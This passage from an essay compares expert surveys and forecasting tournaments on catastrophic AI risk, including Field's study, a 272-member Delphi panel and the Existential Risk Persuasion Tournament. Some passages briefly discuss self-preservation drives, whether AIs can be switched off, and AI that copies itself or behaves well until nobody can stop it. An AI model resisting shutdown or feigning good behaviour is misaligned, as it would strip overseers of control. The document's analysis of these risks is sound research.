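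This makes 5 per cent a poor number for calculating expected harm. Taken literally, a 5 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people is 400 million expected deaths, which would put extinction at the top of almost any list of risks. AI Impacts concedes that many respondents may have been thinking of something other than literal extinction. If extinction accounted for only a tenth of the 5 per cent, the figure would still be 40 million. So a reader who ranks risks by expected harm will side with the specialists unless they reject the researchers' probabilities altogether. The case for rejecting them has some merit, given how much they shift with the wording of the question, but it leaves the reader with no estimate, which is different from having a low one.

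A survey can avoid part of this problem by asking about probability, severity and concern separately, as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did with a panel of 272 experts.

### What safety specialists answer

In February 2026, before a summit of leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, the organisers asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 per cent, five times the machine learning researchers' figure. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14 to 50 per cent.

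The gap is probably real, but "five times" is too precise. The organisers' question did not mention AI, so attendees' estimates could include the risk of nuclear war or an engineered plague. The organisers also chose whom to invite, and one critic complained that they favoured people with a shared outlook. The two groups also overlap more than their medians suggest. In the 2023 survey, 47 per cent of the machine learning researchers who answered the basic extinction question put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

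When the organisers asked attendees where the field should put more effort, 73 per cent wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. They leaned slightly towards doing less work on AI that seizes power for itself. Attendees were judging where extra work would help most, so they could rank a hazard low if it already gets plenty of attention, even if they fear it most. O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents also worried about concentrated power (3.9 per cent named it), so the two groups are closer on this point than usual accounts of their disagreement suggest.

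### Field's survey of 111 AI experts

Neither of the large surveys explains why the groups disagree. Field (2025) investigated why in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe), emailing 1,090 people and getting 111 responses. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, some 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the study.

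Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16.3 per cent worked in industry and 9.3 per cent were safety researchers. These percentages fit a total of 86 people, which suggests that some respondents did not state their job and that about eight were safety researchers. The safety group's nine average scores are all multiples of one seventh, so probably only seven safety researchers rated the statements below. The scale runs from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

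| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
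| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found that the answers tended to go together, and describes two world views. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can switch them off, and that others exaggerate the risks. They also want AGI sooner. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself, and want more caution.

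The pattern is believable, but it doesn't show that AI experts fall into two camps. Field looked at which beliefs correlate, and beliefs can correlate even when most people hold views near the middle. The average score for "catastrophic risks are overstated" was 3.13, close to neutral, and 43 per cent agreed with the statement.

Field's best-known finding is that 78 per cent of respondents (77 in the body of the paper) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This is weaker evidence of agreement with the specialists than it appears, because 43 per cent agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20 per cent must have agreed with both statements. It's easy to agree that somebody should be concerned about a catastrophe. The statement also doesn't specify which catastrophe, so a researcher who was thinking of AI-designed weapons could agree with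 it and dismiss loss of control.

The other much-quoted figure, that only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", comes from Field's abstract and is wrong. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt the same intermediate aims. For example, a system built to run a power grid and one built to prove theorems would both fail at their tasks if someone switched them off, so both would have a reason to prevent it. In the paper's own results, 21 per cent is the share who knew the term well or fairly well. Another 63 per cent had either never heard of it or only heard of it, which leaves 16 per cent who knew a little about it. So at least 37 per cent had heard of it, and possibly many more.

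People can also accept the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term. Just over half of respondents agreed that advanced AIs would develop a drive for self-preservation, which is more than could have been even slightly familiar with the term. On this statement, the academics were only 0.36 points below the safety researchers. The two groups were much further apart on whether we could turn the AI off (1.64 points) and whether AGI was too far away to worry about (1.32). If Field's small sample is representative, they disagree mostly about how soon powerful AI will arrive and whether people could still stop it. Teaching academics what instrumental convergence means would mostly give them a term for an idea they already partly accept.

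### Does unfamiliarity cause low concern?

Field concludes that scepticism about AI safety "may stem more from unfamiliarity" with the literature than from disagreement with it. Others have cited this conclusion without the "may". For example, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Field as showing that experts disagree partly because some have had more exposure to the key safety considerations.

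People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the answers. The seven safety researchers could have produced most of that correlation. If all seven knew the term well, and familiarity made no difference among everyone else, the averages Field reports would imply a correlation of roughly −0.2. Field could easily check this by recalculating the correlation without them.

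Even if the link between reading about AI catastrophe and fearing one survived, it would not show which came first, because people who already fear a catastrophe have the best reason to read about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience of a talk at Harvard answered an adapted version of the 2023 question. Before the talk, their mean answer was 50.5 per cent, against 16.2 per cent among the AI researchers. The researchers answered a slightly differently worded question more than two years earlier, but much of the gap surely reflects who chooses to attend such a talk.

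Expectations about when AGI will arrive could also affect both how much people worry about it and whether they read the safety literature. Somebody who expects AGI within ten years has more reason to do both than somebody who expects it in 2100. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who think AGI is inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 per cent against 1 per cent) and less likely to name hype (2 per cent against 10 per cent).

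The two groups also have opposing career incentives. A safety researcher's funding and standing depend on other people taking the hazard seriously, while machine learning researchers would find it hard to keep working if they believed their field might kill everyone. These incentives don't show which group is wrong, but they mean the groups could keep disagreeing even if everyone had read the same papers.

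Sceptics could use Field's data to argue the reverse of Field's conclusion, because the more concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts. If academics are calm because they are unfamiliar with safety theory, specialists could equally be alarmed because they are unfamiliar with how the systems work. I see no reason in the data to accept one argument and reject the other.

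Field also ran a small experiment, which is better evidence than any of the correlations. The survey randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose a little after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. This counts against the idea that a little information would persuade sceptics. It is weaker evidence about serious study, because the texts took under five minutes to read and only 87 people continued the survey past them, or about 22 per text.

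The 2023 survey gives a hint about longer reflection. Respondents who had thought a lot about the issue gave a median of 9 per cent for extinction or similar disempowerment, compared with 5 per cent for those who had thought little. Grace and colleagues warn that worried people may simply think about it more. But even if thinking caused the whole difference, it would take researchers only a fifth of the way from 5 per cent to the summit attendees' 25. (One table in the paper shows a far bigger effect, with 71 per cent of those who had thought a lot giving extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 per cent chance. It is hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 38 per cent, or with another table in which the median was 5 per cent however much people had thought.)

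An AI safety fellowship with more good applicants than places could largely settle whether studying AI risk raises people's estimates of it or people with high estimates choose to study it. It could select fellows from the qualified applicants by lottery, asking winners and losers for their estimates beforehand and again a year later. Study would be the cause if only the winners' estimates had risen, and self-selection would be if both groups had started high and stayed there. Applicants are already unusual, so paying a random sample of NeurIPS authors to take a course would be an even better test.

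### The case that specialists overrate catastrophe

Self-selection alone could fill a field with alarmed researchers, even if the evidence were weak. For example, 1,000 students might read the same argument and come away with estimates of the risk from AI ranging from zero to 90 per cent. If the 20 with the highest estimates became safety researchers, their median might be 60 per cent, even though they knew nothing the other 980 didn't. They would then work together, review each other's papers and meet few people who found the argument unconvincing.

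O'Donovan and colleagues add, from the sociology of technology, that the people closest to a technology tend to be more uncertain about it than people one step removed. They think most AI researchers see AI as a "normal" technology, whose dangers come from how people deploy it, and they accuse the AI safety field of putting speculative risks ahead of immediate and unequally distributed ones. Their survey supports the claim about what researchers worry about, but it supports the claim about distance less strongly, because they did not compare the researchers with safety specialists. Many specialists also work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, so they may not be further from the technology.

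Field's respondents were generally favourable about the texts they read, but when Field asked what was most implausible or problematic, some criticised the style of argument. One complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and two others objected to predicting the future by extending a trend line. Rae and Alexander's doubts about expert judgement also apply strongly here, because the end of human control over the planet does not involve a well-understood, local mechanism. Specialists have never seen the event whose likelihood they are estimating, so they have had no outcomes to check their estimates against.

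### The case that general researchers underrate it

Machine learning researchers also lack this feedback, and only 10.3 per cent of the 2023 respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares machine learning researchers to software developers, few of whom are experts in cybersecurity. Someone can be very good at making a system work without being good at predicting how it will fail.

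Machine learning researchers' own estimates are also alarming. A 5 per cent chance within 100 years of a catastrophe that kills billions of people is about one in 2,000 a year. That is a thousand times the probability that the Reactor Safety Study gave for the worst credible nuclear accident, which would have killed thousands. If the researchers' estimates are right, their field is far more dangerous than nuclear power was thought to be. It would be strange to cite these researchers as evidence that there's little to worry about, and 70 per cent of them wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

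Researchers could reply that they don't really mean 5 per cent. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment in which college graduates gave risk estimates nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events. AI Impacts answers that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would naturally enter 0 or 1 per cent. That seems right to me for the median, but it doesn't show whether researchers would stand by 5 per cent after an hour's thought.

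The disagreement over the off switch deserves more attention than either side's credentials. Thirty-five per cent of Field's respondents agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. Specialists reply that a sufficiently capable system would foresee the attempt, and might copy itself elsewhere or behave well until nobody could stop it. People can test whether a particular system can do those things, which they can't do for the probability of extinction. Machine learning researchers who think the off switch will always work and specialists who think it won't could each name a test result that would change their minds.

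### What changed in 2026

Some machine learning researchers now describe AI risk much as safety specialists do. Jacob Coxon, a practitioner who had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text, resigned from Anthropic in September. He warned that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

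Coxon's resignation shows that someone can work on AI every day and still fear it. A survey is better evidence of how common that fear is, since researchers who aren't afraid have no reason to resign over it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a November survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked what pace of progress would make researchers most optimistic, 35 per cent chose a slower one. The questions differed, and the respondents may have too, but a change that large would be consistent with a real move towards the specialists' view.

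If researchers' views have changed, the reason may be new evidence or the attention the subject now receives. According to the Associated Press's *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026), debate over whether these scenarios are plausible intensified after several executives endorsed slowing AI down. People who answered a survey that autumn had probably been reminded of extinction recently, which is the kind of salience that Slovic and colleagues described.

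Faster progress is a better reason to reconsider the case against worrying. A good part of that case has been that AGI is far away, a view that 42 per cent of Field's respondents shared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that experts and skilled generalist forecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months to spring 2026. This weakens the objection that AGI is far away, but not the objection that people could switch a dangerous system off.

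Shorter timelines do not always make researchers more pessimistic. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which they gave machines an even chance of beating humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Yet the share who gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction fell from 48 to 38 per cent. Repeating the 2023 questions would help show whether the progress of 2026 has moved researchers closer to the specialists' view.

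## AI safety: a panel of 272 specialists who rated severity and concern separately

In nearly every comparison so far, the two groups answered different questions, so it was hard to tell whether the people or the questions caused the gap. A study of AI specialists helps separate these explanations because one panel ranked the same 24 risks by severity and by concern, and the two orders differed.

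Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran the panel as a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and can revise their own. They held the rounds in September, October and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

### Who took part and what they rated

The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and 214 of them finished all three rounds. Members needed either three substantial publications on AI risk or at least two years of relevant work, for example at an AI safety organisation or a government AI agency. The researchers invited 826 people from their own database and on the recommendation of other participants, and 163 took part. The other 109 or so came through a public sign-up form or professional networks.

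Among panel members who stated their type of employer, 69 per cent worked at universities or other research organisations. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, also mentions "AI risk and governance practitioners from financial services and other large corporates". These practitioners assess AI hazards for a living, so most of them are specialists who work in companies.

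The 24 risks came from an earlier review that had merged 74 existing lists. They range from discrimination and fraud to environmental harm and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Members rated a risk's severity only if they said they had expertise in it, so 163 rated lack of transparency but only 34 rated environmental harm. This rule kept out people who knew nothing about a risk, but it did not limit the ratings to people who study that risk full time, since the average member claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24.

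For each risk, raters divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. The scale described ten types of harm. The two easiest to count were these:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
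| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The panel's "severity" therefore includes likelihood. Someone who thought a disaster would be terrible but almost impossible would put very few points on the top level.

The specialists rated the risks under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments carry on as they are and add no new protections against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they take sensible and affordable steps to reduce those risks.

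### The severity results

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. These five had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (AI that can deceive, design weapons or copy itself, for example) | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
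| Weapons and cyberattacks (people using AI to attack others) | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Under 10% |

The order within this table means very little. Only 0.05 points separate first from fifth, and the margins of error on the catastrophe figures are wide, running from 17 to 26 per cent for dangerous capabilities and from 15 to 28 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks.

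The percentages are also easy to misread. Each is an average of the probabilities experts gave, although MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive page for exploring the results, describes them as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic". Nobody chose a single level, and a minority of high answers can raise an average considerably. If 100 of the 120 raters for dangerous capabilities had said 10 per cent and the other 20 had said 79 per cent, the average would be 21.5 per cent, although five in six raters had given less than half that. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about how much probability to put on catastrophe. The machine learning researchers' 5 per cent for extinction was a median, which a few high answers barely affect.

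Average severity has a different weakness in that it treats the five levels as equal steps. Suppose one risk is certain to cause about 50 deaths, and another has an even chance of killing more than a million people or doing no harm. Both have an average severity of 3.0, but the expected number of deaths from the second is at least 10,000 times as high. A reader who cares most about the worst outcomes should rank risks by the chance of catastrophe. That ranking puts competitive dynamics below power centralisation.

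The risks also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so adding the percentages would count some disasters twice.

The order changes again when the ratings account for mitigations. The chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics falls by more than half, to 7 per cent. Three risks in the table stay above 10 per cent, and environmental harm (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent) are also above that level. OWASP also had to choose whether to account for defences against prompt injection, which looks far more dangerous without them.

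### The same panel's top concerns

Saeri and colleagues also asked every member to choose, from the full list of 24 risks, the three they were most concerned would cause harm over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first at 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralisation (23.5), disinformation and influence campaigns (22.1), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6 each). Loss of consensus reality means that people no longer share a basic understanding of what is true, because AI gives each of them different misinformation.

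These percentages fit about 213 respondents better than 272, so probably only the members who stayed to the end answered. In that case, 57 people chose weapons, which ranked first, and 46 chose dangerous capabilities, which tied for fourth.

Three risks rank in the top five for both severity and concern: weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and dangerous capabilities. The largest difference the paper discusses is for overreliance and unsafe use, which ranked eighth in concern but 20th in severity. This category covers people who trust AI too much, depend on it emotionally, or use it where a mistake is dangerous, such as in a medical emergency.

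Practitioners, including O'Reilly's security staff and the clinicians in the Wolters Kluwer survey, also often worry about overreliance. When the specialists were asked about concern, as practitioners usually are, their ranking moved somewhat closer to the practitioners' ranking. Changing the question can move a risk 12 places within one panel, so a gap of that size between two groups who answered different questions is weak evidence that the groups disagree.

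The change of question may not fully explain the difference in ranking, because about 111 members rated the severity of overreliance, whereas everybody could name it as a concern. Unlike severity ratings, a top-three question also ignores lower choices and splits the vote between similar risks, as does the London survey's question about the greatest worry. If nobody had chosen both disinformation and loss of consensus reality, a single category covering the two would have had 43.7 per cent and come first by a wide margin.

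### Two explanations for the gap

Saeri and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that salience may make people worry more about risks outside their own field. Nearly everyone on the panel has presumably seen a colleague or student accept a wrong answer from a chatbot, while few have seen an AI-designed weapon. The other is that panel members care about things the severity scale does not measure.

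The scale gives some support to the second explanation. Its ten types of harm include property damage, privacy and democratic norms, but none covers emotional dependence or weaker social ties, both part of the study's definition of overreliance. A rater who thought AI would leave millions of people lonelier would have had no obvious place to record that. The researchers acknowledged a similar gap for the welfare of AI systems. They left that risk out of their main charts because the scale had no category for harm to an AI, and they warned readers not to take the risk's low ratings to mean it is unimportant.

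Some members' written reasons are consistent with this. One set aside risks that companies and governments would probably fix soon, such as data leaks, and looked for harms that would be hard to prevent or reverse. This member chose overreliance, writing that it "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing". Another picked the related risk of losing human agency, partly because others would neglect it. Both were thinking about where attention would do most good. That is a sensible way to answer a question about concern, but it differs from estimating the damage by 2030. The researchers chose which comments to publish, so the published comments don't show how common such reasoning was.

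### How the public data could separate them

The researchers have published their data. If the files keep each person's answers together, anyone could compare how often members with and without claimed expertise in overreliance named it as a top concern. If a much smaller share of the experts named it, the better explanation would be that the risk is more salient to people outside the field. If the shares were equal, the experts were just as concerned as everyone else despite their low severity ratings, and the scale would be the more likely cause.

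Self-selection complicates this comparison, because experts in overreliance might name it more often than outsiders even if salience had also raised the outsiders' figure. Calculating the same ratio for every risk would address this. If experts are typically three times as likely as outsiders to name their own subject, but experts in overreliance are no more likely than outsiders to name it, then outsiders are unusually drawn to that risk.

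A second check would compare the severity ratings and top concerns of only those members who rated the severity of both overreliance and weapons. There are about 34 of them if expertise in one subject is unrelated to expertise in the other. If they also placed overreliance much higher in concern than in severity, the gap could not be due to different people rating each risk.

The data are much less useful for comparing practitioners with specialists. The supplement lists members by type of employer but gives no results by employer or profession. Only nine members worked at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, while 12 worked in government and 30 at other companies. Even if all 30 answered the question about concerns, a gap of less than about 16 percentage points between their figure and the researchers' for a typical risk could plausibly be due to chance.

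### Objections to the panel's estimates

Some of the usual objections to expert surveys apply more to the size of the estimates than to their ranking. Self-selection probably gave the panel too many worried people, but if that raised every estimate by half, the ranking would stay the same.

Members' own fields are a bigger problem for the ranking, because some fields may attract more alarmed people than others. The question about concerns is a partial check, since everyone could choose any risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first there too, so their high severity rating does not depend only on weapons specialists. Competitive dynamics has less support, because it tied for the highest average severity as rated by the 68 people who claimed expertise in it but was not among the whole panel's top five concerns. Either its experts are unusually alarmed or other members preferred to name the harms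 that a race might cause.

The financial threshold for catastrophe is low. A loss of $100 billion, roughly a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, is at the same severity level as a million deaths. One panel member pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, this would count as catastrophic on the scale, even in a future that was going well overall.

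Raters may also have disagreed about whether to add up losses over time. In several comments on fraud, cyberattacks and false information, raters treated losses of $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years, as catastrophic. One thought AI-assisted scams had already passed that level. Anyone who counted this way should have put the chance of catastrophe from fraud close to 100 per cent, while a rater who had a single disaster in mind might have said 1 per cent, so the average of their answers would reflect neither view.

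This makes the paper's policy argument harder to accept as it stands. Saeri and colleagues say that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks, and they cite guidelines for dams. A dam with a 10 per cent chance of killing a million people would certainly be intolerable. Five years of expensive fraud is bad, but governments already tolerate it.

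The researchers themselves add that the panel's members have no record of accurate forecasts, and that skilled generalist forecasters tend to give much lower probabilities to extreme outcomes. Later events may not show who was right, because both scenarios are conditional. If governments introduced strict new rules in 2027 and no catastrophe followed, the business-as-usual estimates would remain untested. Some thresholds, such as a global breakdown of truth and trust, would be hard to judge even afterwards.

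### A survey of national security practitioners

A 2026 survey asked people in American national security a similar question. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers 111 people gave between 30 April and 15 July. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The think tank sent 350 invitations through professional networks and offered $150 for a completed survey. Of the respondents, 87 per cent had worked for the US government.

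Respondents ranked their top three AI threats to US national security, and 72 per cent included adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation followed at 51 per cent, then security flaws in AI systems and people gradually ceding agency to AI, at 39 per cent each.

The Delphi panel also put weapons first and disinformation near the top. Its second concern, power centralisation, is not among the national security respondents' top four, but they were asked about threats to one country's security and had little reason to mention the distribution of wealth and power. The percentages are not comparable either, because the Delphi panel chose among 24 risks.

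The similar order mostly shows that two sets of specialists agree, rather than that practitioners agree with specialists. The respondents are national security practitioners, but 85 per cent of them work on identifying or analysing AI's risks and opportunities or on strategies for dealing with them. Many are therefore AI risk specialists who work in or near government. The two groups overlap a little, since Tkeshelashvili is also a co-author of the Delphi paper, many of whose authors sat on its panel.

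The national security respondents seem less pessimistic about catastrophe. Only 26 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. The Delphi panel's average for dangerous capabilities alone was more than twice that, for a period about 20 years shorter. Most of this difference could come from the definitions, because a purely financial loss would not qualify under the national security survey's definition. The same respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, so many of them must think that people could lose control of AI without mass deaths, or have understood "outside human control" fairly loosely.

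Overreliance appears again in the survey's section on nuclear weapons, which only respondents with relevant expertise answered. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, tied with mistaken or ambiguous AI advice as the top AI-related risk to nuclear weapons systems. Sixty-two per cent of these respondents put each in their top three. The Delphi panel had ranked overreliance 20th in severity across all uses of AI. Both rankings could be right, since a single entry for overreliance covers both trusting a chatbot's essay and trusting a false missile warning, which has far worse consequences.

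Specialists and people who do the practical work may disagree about the risk of biological weapons. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, about 25 respondents answered the section on chemical and biological weapons, and 70 per cent of them said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. A commentator in the report was surprised by this, having found less agreement in conversations with people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience, though that is only one person's impression. Laboratory experience might make people less worried because, as several survey respondents noted, an attacker who had designed a pathogen would still have to grow, store and spread it.

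## AI safety: forecasting tournaments that scored specialists and generalists

The Delphi panel's estimates would deserve more weight if specialists had a record of forecasting well. Nobody has checked most of their claims, but the Forecasting Research Institute has asked AI experts and superforecasters the same questions and begun to score their answers.

Superforecasters are people who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within two years. They are good at judging probabilities, but few of them work on AI, so they can't represent practitioners, who see AI fail in their daily work. Comparing superforecasters with specialists tests whether knowing the field adds anything to skilled judgement, but not whether daily experience does.

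### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely the probabilities people state match how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives 50 events a 20 per cent chance each, about ten of them should occur. But calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a city where it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

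The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling the wet days from the dry ones. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst. A forecaster who gives an 80 per cent chance of rain would score:

- (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains
- (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry

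Averaging scores over many questions reduces the role of luck. A forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. On one of the institute's leaderboards in October 2025, superforecasters averaged 0.081 and the language model GPT-4.5 averaged 0.101, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute's first comparison of this kind, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT came out. Roughly half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers. The experts included some practitioners, such as AI researchers at leading laboratories, as well as specialists, such as people who study existential risk at think tanks.

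Participants answered questions about the next few years and the rest of the century. Over four stages, they wrote down their forecasts and reasons, worked in teams and revised their answers. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward accuracy, so the institute used "reciprocal scoring" for dates after 2030. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and closer predictions earned better scores. Participants could also earn bonuses for persuasive arguments.

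Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median estimates from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

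For 2100, the AI experts' estimate of catastrophe was almost six times the superforecasters', and their estimate of extinction about eight times.

The two groups disagreed much less about the order of the risks. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4 per cent against 2.13 per cent), but less likely to cause extinction (0.074 per cent against 0.38 per cent). A nuclear war could easily kill a tenth of humanity, but is much less likely to leave fewer than 5,000 survivors. The experts also thought AI was more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the experts' estimate for nuclear extinction as 0.55 per cent. On these figures, both groups thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to wipe out humanity.

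The two groups also mostly agreed about which risk deserved the most attention. Before and after the tournament, the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world that otherwise spent nothing on these risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time, except that after the tournament superforecasters gave nuclear risk more of the $50 billion than AI.

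### Why debate changed so few minds

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although the institute paid them to persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when the outcome was unlikely to embarrass them soon. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

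The extreme long-range forecasts only weakly support this, because someone who sincerely expects dangerous AI in 2060 will give unusual answers about 2100 and ordinary ones about 2024. The misjudgement of other people's views is stronger evidence, though it may only mean that worried people talk mostly to each other.

Participants who did best at reciprocal scoring, which measures how well they predicted others' answers, gave lower estimates of risk, but this may not favour the sceptics. Hadshar reports that superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together, so their skill at predicting one another's answers may be unrelated to how well they predict the future.

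The experts were also an unusual group. Commenters on the announcement point out that 51 per cent of experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of superforecasters. They also note that about 42 per cent of experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a major concern, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. Other AI experts might have given a considerably lower median than 12 per cent.

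### How the groups scored on questions that have resolved

So far, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

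Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Experts had given that outcome an 8.6 per cent chance and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Treated as yes-or-no forecasts, these have Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95, both close to the worst possible score of 1. On MMLU, a test of knowledge across dozens of academic subjects, experts gave a 25 per cent chance to the result that models achieved, and superforecasters 7.2 per cent.

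Across four such questions, the experts had given what happened an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. The experts were clearly less wrong, but the four questions are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because language models improved faster than expected and anyone who didn't foresee that was likely to be wrong on all of them.

Both groups made the opposite error on green technology, where they overestimated progress. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. This may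 partly explain why the overall scores were level.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. That gain is several times the largest difference between groups, so on these questions combining many forecasts improved accuracy much more than picking the right kind of forecaster.

### What the AI surprises imply about risk

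If superforecasters expected AI progress to come too slowly, their estimates of AI risk may have been too low for the same reason. Their answers to a follow-up survey suggest by how much. When asked to suppose that AGI (cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or something equally transformative) had arrived by 2070, superforecasters raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent.

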